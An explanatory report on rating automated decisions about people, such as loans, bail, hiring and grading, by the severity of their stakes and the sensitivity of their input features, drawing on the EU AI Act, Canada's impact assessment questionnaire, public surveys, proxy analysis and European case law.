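# Rating automated decisions by stakes and feature sensitivity: credit, bail, recruitment and exam grading

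## Automated decisions about people, and the two ways of rating them

An automated decision system is software that uses data about a person to make, or help somebody make, a decision about that person, who is called the decision subject. Banks use these systems to approve loans, judges consult them before deciding who waits for trial in jail, employers screen job candidates with them, and education authorities have used them to award grades. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that decision makers are usually far fewer than decision subjects and can choose how to act on a prediction, while decision subjects can only respond, appeal or contest.

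Regulators, researchers and organisations rate these decisions by their stakes and by the sensitivity of the features they use. Stakes are how serious the consequences of a decision, and of an error in it, are for the decision subject. A feature is one item of input data that a model uses, such as income or number of past arrests. Its sensitivity is how objectionable or harmful it is to use in a given decision. The ratings guide how much an institution should disclose about its system, and to whom.

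### From application form to decision

Lenders have scored loan applicants for decades, so a loan is the easiest case to follow. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, describes the steps for its examiners in the manual chapter *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), whose text dates from March 2007.

A lender starts with an applicant's features. According to Ulster Bank's *What is credit scoring?*, the bank looks at what customers write on the application and at credit agencies' records of payments and court judgments. The FDIC chapter lists length of employment, time at the current address, renting or owning, and income as typical application features. A few features can represent a person poorly. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) gives the example of a German form for care allowances, which rates a person's independence in daily activities on a four-point scale and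 captures badly any condition that comes and goes. Credit files can also be misleading. Some lenders have not reported their customers' credit limits to the credit bureaus, and a scoring model may then substitute the highest balance a customer ever drew. This makes the customer seem to use more of her available credit than she does, which lowers her score.

The next step is a model built from the records of earlier customers. The modeller gathers accounts that went well and badly, normally at least 1,000 of each, plus about 750 rejected applicants, and has to infer how the rejected applicants would have repaid. Statistical analysis narrows what may be hundreds of candidate features to a small group that predicts repayment, and assigns points to each possible answer. Examiners expect the bank to leave out anything that the law forbids in credit decisions, such as race.

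*Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021) describes an invented scorecard that adds up points to score loan applicants. An applicant gets 48 points for owning real estate, 44 for owning a car and 37 for having no assets. Having at most one earlier credit approval from the same bank earns 33 points, and having more than two earns 37. The applicant in the scenario scores 201, below the threshold of 210, so the bank refuses the loan.

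That total is a risk score, a prediction about a person, in this case about repayment. On its own, a score does little more than rank applicants. The bank has to calibrate it by working out the default rate at each score among its own customers. In a hypothetical example from the FDIC, a credit bureau's chart shows that one in 20 borrowers at a given score defaults, but a bank finds that five in 20 of its own customers at that score do.

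The threshold, or cut-off, that turns the prediction into a decision is a business choice. Management weighs the revenue from extra approvals against the losses they bring, and can lower the cut-off when it wants more customers. An applicant with 201 points could therefore get the loan a year later without having changed. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of how people interpret explanations of AI output, showed participants a scenario in which a finance company uses six financial features to compute a score from 0 to 100 and approves a higher credit limit at 50 or above. The six features can explain why an applicant scored 47, but not why the cut-off is 50.

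People can step in at several places along this path. In business lending, staff gather the borrower's data, which *Managers versus Machines* (2022) counts as a human intervention that affects the scorecard's preliminary rating. A loan officer later adjusts that rating and sets the final one. In card lending, some banks send everybody whose score falls within a set band to a person for review. Similarly, the experimental system in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) accepts or rejects clear applications for business insurance and refers doubtful ones to human underwriters. Staff may also override the score, approving an applicant below the cut-off or refusing one above it.

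Whether human involvement helps an applicant depends on how the person uses the power to override a score. A loan officer can listen when an applicant explains that her credit file contains an error. An automated process may give her no such chance. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, presents this as one of the main objections to full automation. But officers who override scores inconsistently may end up treating similar applicants differently on a ground that the law prohibits, as the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second Review Process* warns lenders. The FDIC is also wary of frequent overrides, because a high volume of them amounts to having no cut-off.

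Newer systems often replace the points table with machine learning, and their inputs may be images or free text. The sequence of features, prediction and decision stays the same.

### Stakes and feature sensitivity

This sequence can produce either a film recommendation or a bail decision. In *Importance of Interpretability*, Christoph Molnar uses a film recommender as his example of a low-risk system because its mistakes have no serious consequences. In a bail decision, by contrast, a judge can release the defendant before trial, release them under conditions such as supervision, set money bail, or detain them. The software predicts whether the defendant will miss the court date or commit a new crime. Liu and colleagues stress that the law presumes defendants innocent at this stage, so an error can jail someone who has not been convicted of the charge and would have returned for trial.

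Errors in a person's favour matter too. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) lists both the wrongful denial of parole and the release of dangerous criminals on bail among the severe consequences of opaque models. Releasing dangerous criminals harms third parties. A rating based only on the effects on the decision subject leaves out that harm, although a judge will certainly have it in mind.

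Repayment history and ethnic origin, two possible inputs to the same loan decision, differ in feature sensitivity. Few applicants would object in principle to a lender checking whether they repaid earlier loans, since the record is of their own conduct and bears directly on whether they will repay the new one. Ethnic origin is a protected characteristic, meaning that the law forbids discrimination based on it, and European data protection law gives it extra protection as special category data. An applicant may object to its use even if it improves the prediction.

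Sensitivity here means how objectionable it is to use a feature in a decision, not how far the output moves when the input changes, which is the statistical meaning. The invented scorecard gives men 39 points and women 37, a small gap compared with the 11 points between owning real estate and having no assets. Yet a woman who falls one point short of the threshold doesn't get a loan that a man with otherwise identical answers would get. Sex has little weight in this score, but using it is still highly objectionable. A feature's sensitivity also depends on the decision. A patient expects a hospital to use her medical history but would be alarmed to find it used in her credit score.

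Either rating can be high while the other is low. A family that loses a mortgage because of missed payments suffers a serious loss, but payment history is an unremarkable feature to use. If a film service used its customers' sexual orientation to choose what to suggest, a bad suggestion would do a viewer almost no harm, but many viewers would still object to the use of that information.

High stakes also raise objections that changing the features cannot remove. COMPAS is a tool that predicts reoffending, and according to the news organisation ProPublica, its false alarms were nearly twice as common for Black defendants as for white ones. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Arvind Narayanan (2025) asks whether using COMPAS would be just if that disparity had never existed. He leaves the question open, but notes that detaining people based on a prediction locks them up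 for what they may do, which was controversial long before anyone measured racial gaps in software.

High stakes and sensitive features often occur together in practice, which makes them easy to confuse. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes its central cases as decisions with important stakes for society and, separately, as decisions about which the United States has long had worries over discrimination. Removing the protected characteristic does not separate the two concerns, because other features can be proxies, meaning that they are not themselves protected but carry information about a protected characteristic. A home address can be a proxy for ethnicity where ethnic groups live in different neighbourhoods.

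### Why anyone sorts decisions

The most obvious reason is that checking takes time and skilled labour. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Credit Scoring Overview*, automation cut mortgage approval in the United States from many weeks to days, and the credit review within it to minutes. Requiring a specialist to re-examine every application would undo much of that gain. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, accept that expert review causes delay and propose basing the amount of review on risk. Where risk is low, the software runs independently while people monitor it and intervene when something looks wrong. Where risk is medium or high, people take an active part in the decisions, and for the most sensitive uses they keep final authority over the system.

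A uniform rule would either impose the same duties on a spam filter as on a bail tool or let the bail tool escape scrutiny. When the European Commission prepared the EU's AI Act, its impact assessment included an option of mandatory requirements for all AI applications, whatever their risk. The Commission preferred mandatory requirements for high-risk applications and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest, because it judged that this gave proportionate safeguards at a limited administrative burden. The case for sorting systems by risk is stronger if only a small minority are serious, and the German regulator thinks this is so. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels* puts the vast majority of AI applications, including spam filters and personalised product suggestions, in the group without particular risks.

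Serious decisions also create a duty to justify them. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. Even if he applies this rule consistently, it is arbitrary because it does nothing to produce a winning team. Private firms are often legally free to be this arbitrary, but people would not tolerate it from a lender or employer. The chapter argues that, once stakes are high enough, respect for those affected obliges the decision maker to have good reasons. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) draws a similar line, with far more regulatory scrutiny for systems that can harm human rights than for systems that process objects.

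However, sorting decisions by stakes can miss harm that builds up across many small ones. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) includes research on public services in which badly managed low-stakes decisions add up to systemic bias. An institution that rates each decision separately and lets the low-stakes ones through without close review has no step at which it would notice their combined effect.

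### Separate origins

Rating by stakes grew out of risk regulation, which sets stricter rules for more dangerous products. An early model is the 1976 US law on medical devices, which created a three-class system based on risk, according to the history published by the FDA, the American regulator of drugs and devices. Legislators did not call the system risk-based at the time, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Legislative History of the Medical Device Amendments of 1976* (2010). The AI Act applies the same idea to software, with rules meant to match the "intensity and scope of the risks", according to the European Commission's *Recital 26*. Risk in that law combines the probability of harm with its severity. Stakes correspond roughly to severity, so a very reliable bail tool would still be high-stakes.

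Rating by sensitivity comes from privacy law. *The Difficulty of Defining Sensitive Data* (Quinn and Malgieri, 2022) traces it to early data protection statutes in Sweden and the German state of Hesse. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development then recommended the concept internationally, though it doubted that anyone could define a set of data that is sensitive everywhere. A Council of Europe convention of 1981 nevertheless named categories, and EU law extended them in 1995 and again in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The usual justification was that using such data could lead to discrimination. On Quinn and Malgieri's reading, the European Court of Human Rights has gone further and treats special protection for such data as a requirement of the right to private life in itself.

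The second rating, feature sensitivity, comes partly from privacy law and partly from anti-discrimination law. Anti-discrimination law governs how an institution treats people, while privacy law also restricts the handling of data itself. The ban on using race in American credit scorecards comes from anti-discrimination law.

Solove (2024) would drop the sensitivity rating altogether. In *Data Is What Data Does*, he argues that the protected categories are arbitrary, that their borders are blurred, and that machine learning can infer sensitive facts from almost any data, so nearly everything becomes sensitive. He wants the law to look at harm and risk instead. His point about inference is persuasive, since a film service could probably guess a good deal about its users from their viewing history alone. But if one applicant is refused a loan for missed payments and another is refused the same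 loan because of her sex, the stakes are the same and their complaints are very different. Solove can count discrimination as a harm in its own right, but he would then have to ask again which features a decision may use.

### What should be disclosed?

Transparency is any disclosure about an automated decision, from the bare fact that an institution used a model to the model's full workings. *Path To Gain Functional Transparency In Artificial Intelligence With Meaningful Explainability* (2023) describes it as the idea that people who use, oversee or are affected by an algorithm should be able to see what drives its decisions. The idea goes back to the automated consumer credit of the 1970s. The bank could disclose that it scored the applicant with 201 points, that she missed the threshold by nine points, or the points table itself. The table is an interpretable model, one simple enough for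 a person to follow from input to output. If the model were more complex, the bank might offer a post hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for the output afterwards. It could give any of this to the applicant, to a supervisor or to the public. Disclosure also makes gaming easier, because applicants may change their features to get a better decision without changing what the decision is meant to measure. For example, if a lender rewards a long gap since the last credit application, an applicant who knows this can wait before applying.

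Rating a decision by its stakes and the sensitivity of its data is quicker than making a fresh inquiry into every system, but the two ratings may not be enough to decide what should be disclosed. Narayanan gives a reason for doubt when he separates discrimination from the lack of procedural protections such as explanation and appeal. Governments have used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, often from flawed data and with no chance to appeal, and in the Netherlands the resulting scandal brought down the cabinet. People accused in this way need to see the data behind the accusation and to have somebody who must hear their answer. The high stakes establish that the state owes them something. It is less obvious that an official could work out from the two ratings that they need these protections and not a description of the model.

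## How the stakes of a decision are rated

Regulators and researchers rate stakes by judging several factors separately, usually how severe the harm would be, how probable it is, whether anyone can undo it, how many people it would affect and whether the decision subject can go elsewhere. Rating methods differ mostly in who does the judging. A legislature can publish a list of serious uses, an institution can fill in a scored questionnaire, or a researcher can ask members of the public.

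### The parts of a stakes rating

Severity is the hardest part to put into numbers, because much of the harm is not financial. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, note that a loss of privacy may leave no visible evidence, and that property can be worth more to its owner than its market price. Courts do sometimes put a price on such harm. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the European Commission had unlawfully transferred to a country outside the EU. But the Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act concluded that effects on fundamental rights could not be expressed in money. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead. An official could then rate a month in jail as worse than a refused credit card without putting a price on either.

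The probability of harm depends on which event one counts. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses one applicant in 10,000. The risk to any single applicant is tiny, but if 50,000 people apply in a year, the lender should expect about five wrongful refusals, and the chance of at least one is above 99%. The number of applicants therefore changes the rating even when the risk to each one stays the same. An analyst who only counts past cases will assign zero probability to harms that have not happened yet. Starting from a prior assumption and updating it with evidence avoids this.

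Reversibility is whether an error can be repaired. A bank that finds a mistake in a credit file can reconsider the application within days, but a court cannot give back a month in detention. A wrong exam grade falls between these cases, because the exam board can correct it but the university may already have given the student's place to someone else.

Whether someone can go elsewhere after a decision depends on the market as well as on the decision. A person refused by one lender can try another, but a defendant cannot try another court. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, recount an argument by the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman about hiring. One employer's odd criteria do little harm if other employers use different ones. If every employer buys the same screening software, a candidate it rejects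 may find no job anywhere, so each rejection matters more.

Somebody still has to combine these judgments. The textbook method is expected risk, which multiplies the probability of each possible harm by its severity and adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E is a possible harm, P(E) its probability and s(E) its severity. Under this formula, a harm of severity 1,000 with a probability of one in 1,000 counts the same as a harm of severity 2 with a probability of one half. A rare catastrophe can therefore fall below the threshold for regulation.

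Gasiola and colleagues describe a severity-first alternative. The regulator rates the severity of every system, drops those below a threshold, and estimates probability only for the rest. Starting with probability would produce a different set of high-risk systems, because those with rare but grave harms would be dropped at the first step. They argue that the AI Act implies the severity-first order. With some exceptions, it bans police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public places, however unlikely harm is in a given case.

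### Listing serious uses

The AI Act rates most decisions about people using a list, Annex III, of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system is presumed high-risk if its intended purpose matches an entry. Three of the domains in this report are explicitly covered, through entries for evaluating people's creditworthiness, filtering job applications and evaluating learning outcomes. The annex has no entry for bail, but it covers police tools that assess the risk of reoffending and systems that help courts apply the law to facts. The Act has separate rules for rating AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

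A list takes little effort to apply, and its results are easy to predict. A provider, the company that supplies the system, can tell that its credit-scoring software is on the list without calculating anything.

Article 6(3) then lets some listed systems out, if they pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence the decision. The system must also meet one of four conditions:

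- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a drafted letter.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decision, such as a teacher's usual grading, without replacing the human assessment.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating documents.

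A system that profiles people can never use this exemption. Under the Commission's non-binding draft guidelines on classification, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation does not meet the condition for preparatory work either, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. Software that translates CVs could therefore be exempt from the high-risk duties, but software that ranks the candidates could not. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy (2026).

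Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify, and they gain from a lower classification. Gasiola and colleagues call this danger "risk hacking". A provider could define the harmful event narrowly, or collect little data about outcomes, observe no harm and conclude that the probability is zero. The requirement to document the assessment and register the system is a partial check. The 2026 amendments weakened it by removing the short summary of the provider's grounds from the registration entry. Outsiders can still see which condition a provider relied on, but not its reasoning.

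The Commission can extend the list under Article 7. A new use must fall within one of the eight areas and pose a risk at least equal to that of the uses already there. The criteria for this comparison include all five parts of stakes. The Commission must consider how intense the harm could be, how likely it is on the evidence of past cases, whether it could affect many people or fall disproportionately on one group, whether people can realistically opt out of the outcome, and how easily the outcome could be corrected. Adverse effects on health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible, so a discriminatory refusal can hardly be treated as a minor, correctable error.

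The article's other criteria go beyond stakes and include whether the system processes special category data, how far a person can override it, how large its benefits are and what redress existing law provides. The Act does not weight the criteria, so two officials could apply them to the same system and disagree.

The high-risk duties for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, came into force and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory structures. One standard for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date.

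Under the transition rule reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties apply to a system already in service on the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A credit model that a bank introduces in November 2027 could therefore be exempt for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

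Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". That description is fair for the rating method. The amendments narrowed the meaning of a safety component in a product but left the uses in Annex III and the conditions in Article 6(3) unchanged.

Lists of high-stakes uses leave out whatever their drafters did not foresee, and adding to them can be slow. Better drafting can reduce these weaknesses but not remove them. A tool that ranks applicants for a private flat is not in Annex III of the EU AI Act unless it scores their creditworthiness. The Commission could add it, because access to essential private services is one of the annex's eight areas, but a use outside all eight would need new legislation. The Act's separate list of banned practices, as adopted in 2024, did not specifically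 cover apps that produce fake nude images of real people. Legislators added a ban in 2026, after such apps had spread, and it took effect on 2 December of that year.

A list also groups mild uses with grave ones. Annex III labels as "high-risk" both software that targets job advertisements and software that helps officials examine asylum applications. Someone who doesn't see an advertisement may miss a job opportunity, while someone whose asylum claim is wrongly rejected can be sent back to persecution. The Act partly addresses this by letting the requirements vary with a system's purpose, but the provider then has to judge how serious its system's use is.

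### Scoring a questionnaire

Since 2019, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that automate decisions about people. The assessment is an online questionnaire that gives more than a yes-or-no result. Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026) count 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation, meaning the steps a department has taken to limit harm, in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems under the AI*. The government has revised the questionnaire several times, so the numbers depend on the version.

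Each answer earns risk points. The questions cover how reversible the decision's effects are, how long they will last, how vulnerable the affected people are, the type of algorithm, the source of the data, and whether the system assists an official or replaces one. The tool adds up the points and converts the total to a percentage of the maximum. A score of up to 25% puts the system in Level I, up to 50% in Level II, up to 75% in Level III, and anything higher in Level IV.

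Suppose a department wants software to sort applications for a disability benefit, and the risk questions carry a maximum of 150 points. The department's answers earn 84 points, or 56%, which puts the system in Level III. If its mitigation answers earn at least 80% of the points available, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. That reduces the 84 points to 71.4, just under 48% of the maximum, and the system drops to Level II. If the department earned only 79% of the mitigation points, the system would stay in Level III.

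The level determines what the department must do. According to Irigoyen and colleagues, Level I requires basic documentation, while Level IV, which covers decisions such as parole, requires external peer review and yearly recertification. A department whose score is close to a boundary therefore has a reason to find a few more points of mitigation.

Mitigation probably should not lower a rating of stakes. Some measures reduce the harm to the applicant, such as a quick appeal that restores a wrongly refused benefit. Other measures, such as better records of how the department tested its software, help an auditor, but the applicant loses just as much money. The directive describes its levels by the effects of a decision, from brief and reversible in Level I to irreversible and perpetual in Level IV. Because the points also cover design and data, a simple system that makes a serious decision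 could score lower than those descriptions imply.

The larger weakness is that the department that wants the system answers the questions itself, including whether the stakes of the decision are very high. An official who has spent two years on a project may sincerely believe that its effects are moderate. Irigoyen and colleagues note that departments publish their results, which creates public pressure, and that the Treasury Board, which oversees federal administration, can suspend projects that ignore the assessment. This makes it risky to skip the questionnaire, but a department that answers too favourably to itself runs less risk, unless a reader knows enough about the programme to challenge particular answers.

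### Asking the public

Meyer and colleagues needed a stakes rating for an experiment on model multiplicity, which occurs when several equally accurate models give the same person different predictions. To avoid relying on their own view of which tasks were serious, they first surveyed 199 adults in the United States, recruited through an online platform.

The researchers drew up 18 tasks and showed each participant four at random, so about 44 people rated each task. Participants rated their agreement with three statements on a five-point scale. One was that the scenario described a high-stakes situation. The other two each described a possible error as a big problem. For loans, these errors are approving somebody who will not repay and refusing somebody who would. The ratings therefore cover harm to the lender as well as to the applicant.

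Participants also ranked their four tasks by stakes. A statistical model combined these partial rankings into a single ranking of all 18 tasks, on the assumption that people's choices are consistent with one another. The researchers put the ratings and rankings on a common scale with a mean of zero and averaged them. Tasks above the median counted as high-stakes and the rest as low-stakes. The researchers also measured uncertainty, the degree to which a task lacks an objectively right answer, and found no meaningful correlation with stakes (r = 0.19, p = 0.42). Spotting a tumour, for instance, scored high on stakes and low on uncertainty.

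The table sets eight of the scores from Meyer and colleagues beside the treatment of the same use in Annex III.

| Task | Stakes score | Half | Annex III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting tumours in medical images | 1.61 | High | Not on the list; the product route covers medical devices |
| Deciding eligibility for benefits | 0.92 | High | On the list |
| Putting monitored employees on probation | 0.72 | High | On the list |
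| Approving loans | 0.49 | High | On the list |
| Detecting fraudulent card transactions | 0.44 | High | Exception for financial fraud detection |
| Deciding college admissions | 0.40 | High | On the list |
| Screening résumés for hiring | −0.18 | Low | On the list |
| Upgrading airline seats | −1.94 | Low | Not on the list |

The public and the EU legislature agree about the stakes of loan decisions, but the public rates hiring decisions lower. Participants may have pictured one application among many, where a rejection does little harm, whereas the legislature had in mind the effect on people's careers and livelihoods. This is only a guess, because the survey did not ask for reasons. People who had been out of work for a year might well have rated résumé screening higher. Meyer and colleagues treat their participants as decision subjects because AI now affects most people, but few of them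 may have been subject to any particular decision they rated.

The median split also makes the labels relative, because half the tasks will always count as high-stakes, however trivial or serious the whole set is. Loan approval came fifth of the 18. If the researchers had replaced the five lowest-rated tasks, which include seat upgrades and online reviews, with five that people find more serious than loans, loan approval would have come tenth and counted as low-stakes, even though nobody's opinion of loans had changed. The zero point is relative too, since it marks the average of these 18 tasks and not a neutral level of stakes. A regulator could use the order of the tasks more safely than the labels.

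In the main experiment, which had 358 participants and used eight of the tasks, stakes affected how people wanted an institution to settle disagreements between equally good models. However, the researchers found no evidence that learning about multiplicity damaged perceptions of fairness more when the stakes were higher.

### Absolute stakes and added risk

Annex III, the Canadian questionnaire and the survey mainly rate absolute stakes, meaning how serious a decision is or how bad a mistake would be. The change in risk that AI brings over current practice is separate, and is often called marginal risk. A judge who wrongly detains a defendant does the same harm with or without software. The software adds risk only if it makes wrongful detention more frequent or harder to discover and correct.

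Suppose loan officers wrongly refuse 80 of every 1,000 applicants who would have repaid, and a model would wrongly refuse 60. The stakes for each applicant are as high as before, but the model reduces the overall risk. But if only 20 people are in both groups, the model approves 60 applicants whom the officers would have refused and refuses 40 whom they would have approved. The model leaves those 40 worse off, even though it makes fewer mistakes. If every bank buys the same model, those applicants will also find it harder to get a loan elsewhere.

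The AI Act takes some account of added risk. The exemption in Article 6(3) depends partly on how much a system influences the decision, and Article 7 requires the Commission to consider a system's benefits. Gasiola and colleagues go further by proposing a balancing analysis that weighs a system's expected risk and benefits together with what regulation would achieve and cost. Neither approach requires counting the errors people made before the system was introduced.

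A regulator who considers only absolute stakes may delay a tool that errs less often than the people it would assist. The AI Act regulates the software but not the unaided loan officer, so the more error-prone practice could continue with less scrutiny.

Current practice is hard to use as a baseline because institutions often don't know how well they are doing now. A lender, for example, can only infer whether the people it refused would have repaid. Current practice can also be a poor standard. If judges already detain too many people, a tool that matches them adds no risk but leaves the injustice in place.

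Added risk is most useful to an institution deciding whether to adopt a system and how thoroughly to test it first. It is a weak guide to what the institution owes a particular applicant, because someone refused a home loan needs to know why just as much whether the model is better or worse than the loan officers it replaced.

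## How the sensitivity of a feature is rated

An institution can rate a feature as sensitive because the law lists it, because it is a proxy for something the law lists, or because people judge its use unfair. These criteria often give different ratings. A lender that only checks the legal lists will treat a home address as harmless, while a survey may find strong objections to the use of school grades, which are not on any legal list.

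### The legal lists

Institutions in Europe have to check two lists, which legislators wrote for different purposes. The first is the list of special category data in Article 9 of the GDPR. Bräutigam's *What is in a name?* explains that it covers data that reveal someone's race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data that identify a person, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Article 9 prohibits processing any of these unless an exception applies. The second is the list of protected characteristics in discrimination law, such as the nine in the United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010. The table compares the two lists.

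| Information | Special category data (GDPR, Article 9) | Protected characteristic (Equality Act 2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes |
| Religion or philosophical belief | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes |
| Health | Yes, all health data | Only disability |
| Political opinions | Yes | Only as part of a protected belief |
| Trade union membership | Yes | No |
| Genetic data | Yes | No |
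| Sex | No | Yes |
| Age | No | Yes |
| Criminal record | No, but Article 10 restricts its use | No |

Sex is an example of why the lists differ. A bank that records an applicant's sex handles ordinary personal data, because most people do not keep their sex secret and many forms ask for it. But if the bank refuses a woman a loan because of her sex, it discriminates against her. Conversely, Article 9 covers a hospital's record of a broken wrist because it is health data, but an injury that heals in weeks is not normally a disability.

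A criminal record is neither special category data under the GDPR nor a protected characteristic under the Equality Act. A separate GDPR article allows criminal records to be processed only under official control or where the law authorises it. An employer who rejects an applicant because of a conviction does not in itself breach the Equality Act, although the conviction may also have kept the applicant out of many other jobs.

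Lists also vary between countries. The law professor Paul Ohm gives health, sex and financial information as the usual categories in privacy laws, in an abstract that the privacy blogger Dissent (2014) reproduced. Article 9 doesn't include financial information, so a bank balance can be sensitive under one law but not another. The lists don't show degrees of sensitivity either. Trade union membership and a psychiatric diagnosis have the same status in Article 9, though many people would mind a lender knowing their diagnosis far more than their union membership.

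### Proxies

Removing a protected characteristic from a model does not remove the differences between groups if other features carry the same information. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two ethnic groups. Its model uses the applicant's address but not their ethnicity. It approves 80% of applicants from the north of the city and 40% of those from the south, whatever their ethnicity.

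| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants from the north | 800 | 300 |
| Applicants from the south | 200 | 700 |
| Approved in the north (80%) | 640 | 240 |
| Approved in the south (40%) | 80 | 280 |
| Total approved | 720 (72%) | 520 (52%) |

The model treats neighbours from the two groups identically, yet group A's approval rate is 20 percentage points higher. The share of applicants living in the north differs by 50 points between the groups, and the approval rate differs by 40 points between the north and the south. The gap is the product of these two differences, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. An address that strongly predicts ethnicity therefore does no harm of this kind if the model ignores it, while a weaker proxy can do a lot of harm if the model relies on it heavily.

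Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. For a feature X and a protected characteristic A, the formula is:

I(X; A) = Σ p(x, a) × log₂ [ p(x, a) / (p(x) × p(a)) ]

Here p(x, a) is the share of people who have both the value x and the characteristic a, p(x) and p(a) are the separate shares, and the sum runs over every combination. If the feature and the characteristic are unrelated, p(x, a) equals p(x) × p(a), so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero. In the lender's case the result is about 0.19 bits. With two groups of equal size the maximum is 1 bit, which would mean that a person's group could always be determined from their address.

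A simpler measure is how often somebody could correctly guess the characteristic from the feature. Guessing group A for every northern address and group B for every southern one would be right for 1,500 of the 2,000 applicants, or 75%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Testing features one at a time can miss proxies that work in combination. If eleven features each point to the right group only 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right about 75% of the time, as often as the address. A more reliable test is to train a model to predict the protected characteristic from all the features together. *What's Privacy Good for?* (Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan, 2025) reviews research suggesting that such a model can succeed, because records of people's behaviour often encode their demographics and even their psychological characteristics.

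The lender can run these tests only if it knows its applicants' ethnicity, which is information that Article 9 restricts. There is also no particular score that makes a feature a proxy. For example, income differs between men and women, but a lender has an obvious reason to ask about it. The lender could check whether the address still predicts repayment among applicants with the same income and payment history. If it does not, the lender could drop the address without losing accuracy. If it does, the lender has to weigh that accuracy against the 20-point gap.

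### When an inference counts as sensitive data

The Court of Justice of the European Union has extended the legal list to cover some proxies, and its leading judgment is *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022). According to the law blog Inside Privacy, a Lithuanian law required people who received public funds to declare their interests, including information about a "spouse, cohabitee or partner", and the declarations appeared online. A partner's name is not on the Article 9 list, but it usually shows whether the partner is a man or a woman, and so may reveal the declarant's sexual orientation. The court held that Article 9 protects data that disclose such a fact indirectly.

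On 4 October 2024 the court applied the same reasoning to shopping. A pharmacist trading as Lindenapotheke sold non-prescription products online that only pharmacies may sell. A competitor sued, arguing that he was processing customers' health data without their consent. According to LexBlog, the Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, thought the orders did not allow a sufficiently probable conclusion about anyone's health. A customer may, for example, be buying cough syrup for a neighbour. The court disagreed and held that order data count as health data if someone can infer a person's health from them by association or deduction. The law firm Bird & Bird reads the judgment as confirming a broad interpretation of special category data, and the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran notes that the court relied on its own earlier rulings.

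The judgments make it unsafe to rate a feature by its label. Card payment records bought by a lender, for example, would include political donations and payments to pharmacies and places of worship. It is less certain how far the reasoning extends. In the example above, 78% of applicants with a southern address belong to group B, so an address is a fairly good basis for deducing group membership. But neither case concerned a statistical link between an address and an ethnic group, and a rule that covered every such link would make most application forms special category data.

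### Which features people think unfair

*Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 576 Americans about the inputs to COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, and made no direct use of the legal lists. Of the respondents, 196 were experienced workers on Amazon's crowdwork platform and 380 came from a survey panel chosen to resemble the population.

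Participants read that judges in Broward County, Florida, used a computer program to help decide who could be released on bail. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that it was fair to use each of ten features, with a sample question from the COMPAS questionnaire to illustrate each one. They also rated every feature on eight properties:

- whether anyone can assess it reliably
- whether it is relevant to the decision
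- whether it is private
- whether the person can change it by choice
- whether it can cause the person to breach bail
- whether using it can cause a vicious cycle
- whether using it can harm groups that the law protects
- whether belonging to such a group can cause it

The table gives the crowdworkers' ratings of fairness.

| Feature | Sample question | Mean fairness (1–7) | Judged it unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
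| Current charges | How serious the charge is | 6.38 | 3% |
| Defendant's own criminal history | Number of parole violations | 6.37 | 3% |
| Substance abuse | Hard drug use as a juvenile | 4.84 | 24% |
| Stability of work and housing | Trouble paying bills | 4.49 | 29% |
| Personality | Ability to sweet-talk people | 3.87 | 44% |
| Criminal attitudes | Whether the hungry may steal | 3.63 | 51% |
| Neighbourhood safety | Crime in the area | 3.14 | 64% |
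| Criminal history of family and friends | Friends' arrests | 2.78 | 67% |
| Social life and free time | Feeling left out | 2.70 | 70% |
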